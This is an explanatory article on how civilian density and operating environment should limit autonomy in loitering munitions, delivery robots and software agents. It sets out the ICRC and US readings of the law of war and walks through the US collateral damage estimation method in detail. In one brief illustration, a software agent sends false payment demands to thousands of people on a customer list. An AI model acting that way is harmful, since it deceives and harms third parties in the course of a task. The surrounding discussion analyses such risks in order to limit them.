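# How operating environment and civilian density should limit the autonomy of weapons, robots and AI agents

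## What are autonomy, operating environment and civilian density?

Rules for machines that act without a person at the controls often depend on place. Regulators let drones and driverless cars do more on their own in some areas than in others, and armed forces have mostly kept self-firing weapons at sea or around military bases. Such rules are graded autonomy limits, which let a machine do less without human approval as conditions become more dangerous to other people. Whether these limits make sense depends on what "autonomy" and "place" mean, and each word covers several things that do not always occur together.

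Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that forms the innermost layer of a warship's defence against missiles. It automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15*. No sailor has to select each missile, and over open water little else approaches a ship that fast.

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. It flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of one model, the American-made Hornet, at targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Suppose such a munition is searching for army trucks near a town, where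 the same roads carry delivery vans, farm vehicles and families trying to leave.

A delivery robot, by contrast, is a small wheeled box that carries groceries along a pavement at about walking pace. It has no target or enemy. Its errors are collisions and blocked kerbs, but almost nobody it passes has any part in the delivery.

### Four measures of autonomy

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomy as the ability of a system to act without direct human intervention. The system processes sensor readings with control software and acts on the result. The ICRC treats autonomy as a continuum with many grey areas. But a single scale from manual to fully autonomous is too simple for setting limits, which requires asking about four things separately: which functions people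 have delegated, for how long, over what area, and with what chance to step in.

Delegation by function is easiest to see in Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Many now have what the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls last-mile targeting. The pilot still chooses the target by clicking on an object on the screen, but software then steers the drone toward it, even after jamming cuts the video link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern more widely. Software handled recognition, tracking and navigation, but typically did not find, select and engage targets from start to finish. The Hornet suggests that this has since changed. Delegation can also change in mid-flight. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that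 an operator flies some of Ukraine's long-range strike drones at the start, and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once the drone reaches a designated target grid.

The time and area over which a weapon operates vary just as widely. A landmine can stay active for months. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the user can usually foresee less as the time between activation and strike grows and the area widens. A long-range weapon may still search only a small area. A munition that can strike anywhere within 200 kilometres of its launch point has about 126,000 square kilometres to search, while one that flies 200 kilometres and then searches only a grid square two kilometres on a side has four.

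To intervene, an operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a working link or physical control, according to the ICRC. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft because they fired before their crews could deactivate them. Stopping a machine can also do harm, as when a fast-moving self-driving car halts on a busy motorway.

A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If a first-person-view drone loses its link after the pilot marks a target, the pilot can no longer recall it, but a human still chose the target. Phalanx performs every function from search to kill assessment, but a later version has control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by its manufacturer, RTX. In mid-2024, ten drones in a test near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar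 reportedly cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard software and killed without any human decision on the target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Flying without a live link is now fairly common in Ukraine, according to the article, but letting software choose whom to attack would be new.

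### Autonomous weapon systems and target profiles

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It strikes when sensor readings match a target profile, which is a generalized pattern such as the shape, heat, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user may know what kind of object the weapon is set to strike, but not which one it will strike, or exactly when and where.

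A weapon can fit this definition without artificial intelligence. A simple anti-personnel mine does, and its target profile is a minimum weight. Mines also show that a reliable weapon can have unpredictable effects. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails, from predictability, meaning how well the user can foresee what will happen. An anti-personnel mine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is easy to understand, but the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier or a farmer will step there.

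The definition excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support software, which may recommend a target but leaves the attack to a human. The ICRC cites a SIPRI survey of 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator.

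The exclusions keep the legal question clear, but an operator who approves one recommendation after another may add very little judgement, because people tend to over-trust automated advice. The facts needed to apply the definition can also be hard to establish. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine had documented from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the station, and Ukrainian investigators believe that software chose the final target. If they are right,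 the drone was an autonomous weapon system, but it was not one if an operator had marked the station beforehand and the software only kept the drone locked on to it. Both reports summarise a single New York Times article, and the investigators worked from wreckage.

According to Tu.no, the people beside the wall died where the drone failed to get through. They were in danger because they were nearby, whether a person or a machine had picked the petrol station as the target.

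### What makes up an operating environment

An operating environment is the place and conditions in which a system acts. It includes who and what is present, how fast that changes, and how well the system can sense it. With an autonomous weapon, something in the surroundings, rather than the user, triggers the strike, which Boulanin and colleagues treat as the core problem. The common labels "urban" and "remote" combine features of an environment that a rule may need to treat separately.

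The most obvious feature of an operating environment is its civilian density, the number of uninvolved people per unit of area at a given time. The time matters because a market square may hold two thousand people at noon and nobody before dawn. Exposure is the number of people or interests that an error by the system could affect. For a single strike in an evenly populated place, the number of people exposed is roughly the density multiplied by the area of effect. With 2,000 people per square kilometre and effects that reach 50 metres from the point of impact, about 16 people are exposed. Exposure can be high even where density is low if the harm spreads beyond the immediate area. An explosion at an unstaffed electricity substation in an empty field may injure no one but leave a whole town without power.

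People already consider civilian density when they discuss these weapons. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the drones spend too long over Russian cities and civilians. That article predates the Hornet figures from Rozouvan's defence source, who said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting by September 2026 but did not say how often a person had chosen the target first.

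The number of civilian objects that resemble a target is separate from the number of civilians nearby, and it can matter as much as the quality of the sensor. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which fleeing civilians may also be driving. Suppose a target profile matches 99 per cent of army trucks and, wrongly, 1 per cent of civilian trucks. In a place with ten trucks of each kind, about 1 per cent of the matches will be civilian. If the same weapon is used where there are ten army trucks and a thousand civilian ones, about half will be. A long rural highway can have that second mix of traffic with hardly anyone living beside it, while a crowded port may contain nothing that looks like a submarine.

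Operating environments also differ in how quickly they change. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of a house that stops being a lawful target once enemy troops no longer use it, and of civilians who move in next to a target after the weapon is in the air. A count of people at launch would miss both changes. An apartment block at night is full but may stay that way for hours, while an empty road out of a besieged town can fill in minutes.

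An area with nobody in it can also be hard to sense. At a demonstration the Kyiv Independent attended at a Ukrainian training field, light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself. Shadows and tree cover cause similar problems. One expert told the newspaper that the AI on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian, so a lone figure in a field might be harder to classify than a tank in a village street. Poor communication is a separate problem. The deep sea has almost no people in it, and the ICRC counts the undersea environment among the less complex ones, where a machine's behaviour is easier to predict. But signals to vehicles deep under the sea arrive with a delay, which often rules out direct control.

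The last feature is whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. Researchers have shown that a few small stickers on a stop sign can make the image recognition software of self-driving cars read it as a speed limit. Most people on a city street have no wish to trick a system this way, but the ICRC argues that users in war must assume the enemy is always trying to. A system may therefore face more deliberate interference, such as jammers and decoys, on a front line with no civilians than on a busy street.

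### The rules on attacks, and machines outside war

All of these features matter for three rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. These duties fall on people, so whoever activates an autonomous weapon must meet them without knowing exactly what it will strike.

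No such law governs delivery robots, which offer no military advantage to weigh against an injury to a pedestrian. But their operators also send out machines without knowing whom they will meet. Those people are third parties, meaning that they neither operate the system nor agreed to deal with it. The ICRC reports that in civilian robotics, the tolerable level of autonomy generally falls as the task and the surroundings become more complex, especially where a failure could injure someone or damage property. Software agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by sending messages, changing files or buying things, also affect third parties. An agent that sends a false payment demand to everyone on a customer list may reach thousands of people in a few seconds. Those people are not gathered in one place, so their number per square kilometre is irrelevant, but they are exposed to the agent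 just as pedestrians are exposed to a robot.

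## What must someone who launches a self-targeting weapon know about the area?

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge whether an attack is lawful before anyone knows what the weapon will strike, whereas a soldier with a rifle can look at the target first. The main rules for that judgement are in four articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it accepts the same core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. It disagrees with the ICRC about what those duties require of someone who uses an autonomous weapon.

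### Rules that depend on place and time

Article 52 allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. To qualify, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute because of its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are staying there. The article requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose to presume that it is not.

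Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It contains the proportionality rule and forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Whether a weapon is accurate enough can depend on where it is used. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013) gives the example of the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, and they did hit some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. But firing them at cities was unlawful, because they were too inaccurate to reliably hit military objectives there.

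Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution, which also covers the choice of weapon and warnings to civilians where circumstances permit. What the duty requires depends largely on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. The law may therefore require an attacker to check a quiet village again with a surveillance drone, but not a front line where the drone would probably be shot down.

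Article 58 requires the side under attack, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military objectives and to avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas. The attacker's own duties remain even if the defender ignores this requirement. Someone who launches a weapon to search for army vehicles therefore cannot assume that the enemy has parked them away from houses.

### One judgement for every possible strike

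The ICRC reasons that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence against the adversary, so each one must satisfy the rules on attacks. Those rules bind people, and the weapon strikes without human action once activated, so someone must judge the strikes beforehand. The ICRC concludes that the user must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. The user must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike.

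Judging a whole area is much harder than judging one target, and it quickly gets harder as the area and search time increase. Suppose a civilian vehicle resembling the target has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each square kilometre each hour, and that these chances are independent. A weapon that searches four square kilometres for an hour has about a 4 per cent chance of encountering at least one such vehicle. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, the chance is over 99 per cent.

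The ICRC therefore thinks users can make the judgement only under strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It also wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and has urged states to negotiate a treaty on such limits. It says existing law already requires users to assess every possible strike, but recognizes that states disagree about which specific limits follow from it.

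Under this standard, an attack does not become unlawful merely because something happened that no reasonable user would have expected. But a reasonable user who launches a weapon for several hours over a road out of a besieged town would expect families to drive along that road.

### Why the ICRC prefers tanks to trucks

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while the army uses it this way and, in most cases, at no other time. After the army returns it to its owner, it still has the same shape and heat signature, so it still matches the target profile. A better sensor would not solve this problem, because the weapon would already have identified the vehicle correctly and only its legal status would have changed.

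The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The same weapon might be lawful on another road with no such vehicles.

An enemy submarine largely avoids both problems, since merchant ships are unlikely to match its signature and it does not alternate between military and civilian work. Military objectives by nature generally share its stable legal status and distinctive appearance, so the ICRC recommends that states limit autonomous weapons to these targets. This lowers the risk of striking a civilian object, but strikes must still be proportionate. A tank remains a military objective when it stops beside a school, but attacking it there may be unlawful.

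People are the hardest targets to judge in advance, because their legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers are also protected, and they may lie still, crawl or wave their arms. The ICRC therefore wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A user may also not know what could trigger the weapon. The ICRC compares launching it without that knowledge to blind firing, and considers this indiscriminate even if the weapon happens to hit a military target. The user therefore needs to understand how the sensors and target profile behave in the actual conditions, including darkness, bad weather and enemy deception. Users of ordinary guided weapons already need some of this knowledge. Anyone who launches a GPS-guided bomb has to consider whether the enemy is sending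 false GPS signals, and smoke can keep a laser-guided bomb from finding its target.

### The case that existing law is enough

Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, was replying to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on self-targeting weapons. Schmitt argues that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants can be lawful, because some battlefields have no civilians. The examples are an attack on a tank formation in remote desert and use by warships far from shipping routes. The same weapon might be unlawful beside a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. Schmitt adds that such a weapon must be able to stay inside the area without civilians, through its maximum range, its programming or a time limit. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would have to distinguish civilians from combatants, or it would be indiscriminate by nature.

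Location therefore matters as much to Schmitt as to the ICRC. They disagree mainly about areas that are neither empty nor crowded, where a commander has to act on probabilities.

In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the United States argued that a weapon does not itself have to decide whether a target is lawful, because the legal duties fall on the people who use it. A 2024 US submission to the talks quotes the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* to the same effect. The ICRC agrees that the duties fall on people, but thinks a person cannot meet them without limits on the weapon's task and surroundings. The United States thinks a good-faith assessment of the available information can be enough.

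*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), another US paper, applies this to weapons whose specific targets the commander does not know at activation, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets or a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The commander can satisfy distinction by intending to strike potential military objectives with a weapon that selects them with "sufficient reliability". The paper does not specify how reliable the weapon must be. Alternatively, the commander can deploy the weapon against an area that is itself a military objective, such as the pass. A pass is a military objective because of its location, so the second option conflicts directly with the ICRC's recommendation.

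*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists factors a commander should consider when judging proportionality, including which civilians and civilian objects are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets are there, how well the weapon selects targets, how dangerous its strikes are to people nearby, and how well any precautions work. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States included a similar list in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They also suggested changing where or when the weapon operates to avoid civilians. Poland, Czechia and the three Baltic states were among the sponsors when the proposal returned in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

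Supporters of this reading also point out that human control does not guarantee accuracy. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters in Iraq to identify them by sight and still mistook them for Iraqi ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably distinguish lawful targets from civilians have misunderstood what the law requires.

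These cases show that a person can be worse than a machine at identifying a target, but not that a commander can predict what a machine will encounter several hours later. The Vincennes computers tracked one aircraft in real time, which is far easier than predicting all the traffic in a district.

Article 57 could favour either an autonomous weapon or a human-controlled one. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) read it as forbidding an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. But they note that the autonomous weapon may sometimes be safer, for example if it has better sensors. The ICRC also thinks the rule may require a commander to choose another weapon.

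### Can a commander weigh a whole area in advance?

Expected civilian harm and expected military advantage both vary within a search area. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians, which brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops also brings a greater advantage than destroying one far behind the front. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which kind of tank the weapon will find.

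Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a person set a limit before launch. The commander might program the weapon not to strike a tank if it estimates that the strike would kill more than one civilian, a limit they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The commander could lower the limit remotely after a report of displaced civilians in the area, or refuse to launch if no civilian death would be acceptable. A person would still make the legal judgement, by choosing a number that the weapon applies later.

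This only works if the weapon can estimate how many civilians are near the target. Schmitt and Thurnher think software could make this estimate with methods like those armed forces already use to predict harm before a strike. But people inside a building may be invisible from the air. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, however far away or long afterwards it occurs. A limit on nearby deaths would not account for a strike that kills few people near the target but endangers thousands elsewhere by cutting a city's water supply.

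In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a contribution to the Geneva talks, the United States listed questions worth exploring further, including when a commander may rely on a machine's assessment of a target and which factors should inform proportionality.

### One attack or many?

The rules apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. If a weapon roams for six hours and strikes four times, the definition does not make clear whether this is one attack or four, or when each begins.

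The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that starts at activation. It reasons that people have to make the legal assessment, and the weapon needs no human action after activation. It also cites a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The United States, by contrast, holds that activating a weapon may not be an attack, and that firing one may be only part of an attack.

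How broadly an "attack" is defined affects how much harm a commander may accept. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, judge military advantage from the attack as a whole. Suppose that ten enemy tanks are in the search area and that the commander accepts up to one expected civilian death per tank, although the law sets no such ratio. Nine tanks are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside an apartment building where a strike would kill eight civilians. If the commander averages over the whole operation, the expected harm is 0.8 deaths per tank, so even the strike beside the building falls within the limit. If each strike counts separately, that strike exceeds the limit eightfold.

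The ICRC allows a commander to consider strikes together if they serve one finite operation, such as destroying several radars to disable an air-defence system, but not merely because the same weapon carries them out. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a commander could make a harmful strike lawful just by programming the weapon to keep searching for easier targets.

### When must the operator cancel?

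Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If nobody is watching, however, this may not become apparent until after the strike.

The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon's surroundings and deactivate it in time. Weapons that don't allow this should destroy or neutralize themselves, with a backup that switches them off. The ICRC does not consider these features sufficient precautions on their own. A commander who chose a weapon too fast to interrupt also cannot use its speed as an excuse if another weapon would have allowed a person to intervene.

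The United States accepts that it may be feasible to monitor a weapon and stop it if it malfunctions or circumstances change, but it does not consider this a requirement in every case. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that some weapons will be impossible to contact after launch, especially underwater or where the enemy is jamming communications. But they concede that the decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it. For example, a commander may have studied the daily movements of people in the area, which may change before the weapon strikes.

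Conventional weapons can also strike long after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may take hours to arrive. But its commander can study the surroundings of one known target, while the user of a searching weapon has to predict conditions everywhere the weapon might find a target.

### The two readings applied to one road

Suppose the munition searching for army trucks near a town can strike once and searches a square two kilometres on a side for one hour. Suppose also that its target profile matches 99 per cent of purpose-built army trucks and 1 per cent of civilian ones. If 20 army trucks and 200 civilian trucks pass, as the commander expects, the profile will match about 20 army trucks and two civilian ones, so the munition has roughly a one-in-eleven chance of striking a civilian truck.

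Under the ICRC's reading, this launch is an indiscriminate attack because the commander can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. Under the US reading, this is less certain. If the weapon has a one-in-eleven chance of hitting a civilian truck and each truck carries two people, the expected number of civilian deaths is about 0.18, not counting anyone nearby. A commander might consider that acceptable for a good chance of destroying an army truck. But the commander would also have to show that a weapon with that error rate is reliable enough, and the US papers give no figure for the reliability required.

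The choice of weapon matters too. If a pilot could check the truck on video without risk or loss of effectiveness, Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of Article 57 would rule out the autonomous launch. If jamming prevented the video check, the commander would have a stronger case for launching under their reading, but not under the ICRC's, because the civilian trucks would still be there.

Now suppose the army has closed the road to civilians and a surveillance drone has confirmed that the whole square is empty. Both readings could allow the launch. Twenty minutes later, the town unexpectedly begins to evacuate and a thousand civilian trucks head into the square. If all 20 army trucks are still on their way, about one in three matches will now be a civilian truck. A commander with a working link must call the munition back under either reading.

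If the link is jammed, the commander cannot do this. The United States would judge the decision to launch by what the commander knew at the time, so civilian deaths would not by themselves make it unlawful. The ICRC's test also depends on what was foreseeable, but it would bring closer scrutiny to the decision to leave a weapon searching beside a populated town for an hour with no way to stop it. A ten-minute search would have ended before the evacuation began.

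If the munition targeted tanks instead, few civilian vehicles would match its profile. The commander would still need to know who might be close to a tank anywhere in those four square kilometres.

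## How do militaries estimate civilian harm before a strike?

Before striking a target, many armed forces predict who nearby might be hurt, a process they call collateral damage estimation. The United States has published more about its procedure than most, in an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The first version, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), merged two earlier directives. The Pentagon has also released most of a later version with the same title (2015).

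Newer versions are restricted, so outsiders cannot check the details. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the current version dates from July 2024 and still has five levels of analysis with the same names as in 2015, so the basic structure seems to have survived. Students need a Secret clearance to take the five-day course and must score at least 80 per cent on each of two exams to qualify.

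### Five questions

The analyst works through five questions, which the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, gives in nearly the same words as the instruction:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
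3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill?
5. Would this harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. Someone has to establish it during planning and again before the strike, or the process stops. According to the 2015 instruction, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets, so even a perfect estimate of who is nearby would not prevent those incidents.

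### The collateral effects radius

The analyst answers the second question by drawing a line around the target at the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a given weapon poses more than a set risk to people or buildings. For most of the procedure, that risk is a 10 per cent chance of serious injury to someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer uniform. A person just outside the line may still face a risk of almost 10 per cent.

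The radius accounts for the reach of the blast and fragments, and for two kinds of error. The weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the target may not be exactly where the coordinates put it. For each kind of error, the method uses the distance that covers 90 per cent of cases, then combines the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the weapon lands within 6 metres of its aimpoint nine times out of ten, and the coordinates are within 8 metres of the target equally often, the total error is 10 metres. Military engineers calculate the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and round them up. The Pentagon keeps the resulting tables on a secret network.

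Cyber operations have no equivalent radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to develop their own methods around the same five questions. They also note that a thousand miles of physical distance may matter less than the number of network links to the next system.

### The no-strike list

The analyst also needs to know what the buildings inside the line are for. US regional commands keep a no-strike list, a register of places that forces may not attack unless those places lose their protection. The more sensitive of its two categories includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, dams and plants that could release toxic chemicals. The other includes homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, power stations and food stores. The 2009 briefing put buildings of unknown function in this second category, which gave them some protection by default.

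A school that the enemy uses to store weapons becomes a lawful target, but the command must remove it from the no-strike list before anyone strikes it. For a hospital, the attacker must also give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. The list does not create a safety zone around each place, so forces may still attack a military target beside a school, subject to the proportionality rule.

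No list is complete, so analysts must also search recent images for civilian buildings. They may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house with no roof. The images should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests that the area has changed. Images that old may be adequate for finding apartment blocks, but analysts can learn little from them about who is inside today.

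### Five levels of analysis

The procedure starts with a crude check and becomes more detailed only if that check finds a problem. At each level, the result is "low" if the area inside the radius is clear, and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level. Suppose, using invented distances, that the target is a command post and the nearest house is 200 metres away.

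**Level 1, initial analysis,** uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst confirms that the target is identified and lawful, then looks within that radius for civilian places, human shields and hazards such as chemical plants. If there are none, the commander may use any of those weapons without restrictions. If the radius is 500 metres, the house is inside it, so the analysis continues.

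At **Level 2, general analysis,** the analyst checks whether restricting the strike to precision-guided weapons would be enough. There is one radius for weapons with a single warhead and another for cluster weapons, which scatter many small bombs. Each is based on the largest radius for any guided weapon of its type, so the analyst need not choose a particular bomb yet. If the radius is 350 metres, the house is still too close. Analysts skip this level for unguided bombs and artillery.

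At **Level 3, weaponeering analysis,** the analyst considers a specific warhead and fuse. A delayed fuse lets a bomb bury itself in the ground or enter the target building before it explodes, so earth or walls absorb the fragments. Suppose a small bomb has a radius of 250 metres if it explodes on the surface and 120 metres if it explodes underground. The analyst can then stop with a low estimate, but the estimate holds only if the attack uses a delayed fuse and either that bomb or one with a smaller radius. These restrictions protect the house but make the attack more likely to fail.

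**Level 4, refined analysis,** would be needed if the house were 100 metres away. It assumes that civilians are indoors, so it is based on blast damage to their building rather than on fragments hitting someone outside. The limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage, and the radius depends on the building's construction. Guided bombs must generally explode underground or inside the target. The instruction rules out cluster weapons and strongly discourages unguided bombs and artillery. If the radius for this type of house is 40 metres, the estimate is low.

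At **Level 5, casualty analysis,** the analyst estimates how many people would be hurt. This level is needed if the house is only 30 metres away, because no permitted restriction keeps it outside the radius. Some cases require Level 5 at any distance, including targets with both military and civilian uses. The analyst must also estimate casualties when people are in an outdoor place, such as a park or stadium, inside the Level 3 radius, because Level 4 assumes that everyone is indoors.

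This order saves time and shows that civilian harm depends on more than density. A bomb that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outside, while one that explodes underground has roughly the opposite effect. An airburst may therefore be safer on a street of occupied homes but more dangerous in a crowded market with the same number of people per square metre.

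Commanders can shorten the process in an emergency. When time is short, aircrew or soldiers near the target may make a field estimate, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode" with more risk. The instruction does not require any estimate for tank guns and many smaller guns fired directly at a target, although the law of war still applies to them.

### Population density tables and the casualty estimate

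For Level 5, the analyst needs to know how many people are likely to be in each affected place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces population density tables by country and region. The tables list the number of people per 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres) for more than two dozen kinds of place, including village houses, apartment blocks, schools, restaurants, warehouses and stadiums.

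Each kind of place has separate occupancy figures for day, night and "episodic events", such as religious holidays. A school may be full during the day and empty at night, and a stadium may be almost empty except during matches. The released table has the headings but no numbers. Analysts can replace the standard figures with better local information, for example from watching people come and go, but only while that information remains valid.

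The formula for each affected place is:

Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected floor area is a building's total floor area across all storeys, multiplied by the share of the building inside the radius. The casualty factor is the fraction of people there whom the attack is likely to injure or kill. It is 1 for outdoor places and for buildings that extend into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that extend only into the outer half.

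Suppose a shop and an apartment building stand near a command post. The shop has one floor of 5,000 square feet. Eighty per cent of it is affected, and part of it is in the inner half of the radius. The apartment building has four floors of 5,000 square feet each, and 40 per cent of it is affected, all in the outer half. The numbers in the table are all invented.

| | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Estimate, day | Estimate, night |
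|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop | 4,000 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Apartment building | 8,000 | 0.25 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | | | | 20 | 12 |

During a festival, the shop might stay open at night with ten people per 1,000 square feet. The night estimate would then rise from 12 to 52, although neither the weapon nor the buildings had changed.

The analyst adds any casualties expected from chemical leaks or similar hazards, and any human shields the attack would endanger. The US count excludes voluntary shields but includes people the enemy has forced or tricked into being there. If nobody knows whether the shields volunteered, the analyst must treat them as protected.

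The formula is quick to use, but small changes in the inputs can greatly change its result. Suppose the planners move the aimpoint a few metres, so that the shop is just outside the inner half of the radius but 80 per cent of the shop is still affected. Its casualty factor falls from 1 to 0.25, and the total daytime estimate falls from 20 to 8. The real danger to people in the shop would probably change much less. The instruction warns analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

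### Who may approve the strike

In the 2015 procedure, the casualty estimate helped determine who could approve an attack. The rules of engagement for each operation set a non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeded that value, the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that power.

With a cut-off value of 25, the command in the example could approve an attack by day or night. With a cut-off of 15, it could approve only a night attack, and the analyst would write "Night attack only" beside the estimate. With a cut-off of 10, both estimates would be too high and the decision would go to Washington. But moving the aimpoint would lower the daytime estimate to 8, so the command could approve a daytime attack itself.

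The cut-off value only determined who had to judge whether an attack was proportionate. An estimate above or below it did not settle whether the attack was proportionate or lawful.

CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, describes the same five levels and calls its method fully interoperable with US and NATO methods. It assigns each level to a level of command, so a more senior person must decide as the analysis moves from Level 1 to Level 5. The public US text is less explicit about authority and leaves approval at the first four levels to the rules of engagement.

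France and the United States also describe the remaining risk differently. The French defence staff choose an acceptable risk to civilians for each theatre of operations, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and tighter restrictions on the weapon are supposed to keep that risk constant from Level 1 to Level 4. According to the US text, the risk is slightly higher at Level 4. France also counts civilians who gather voluntarily to discourage an attack, as long as they do not block enemy forces.

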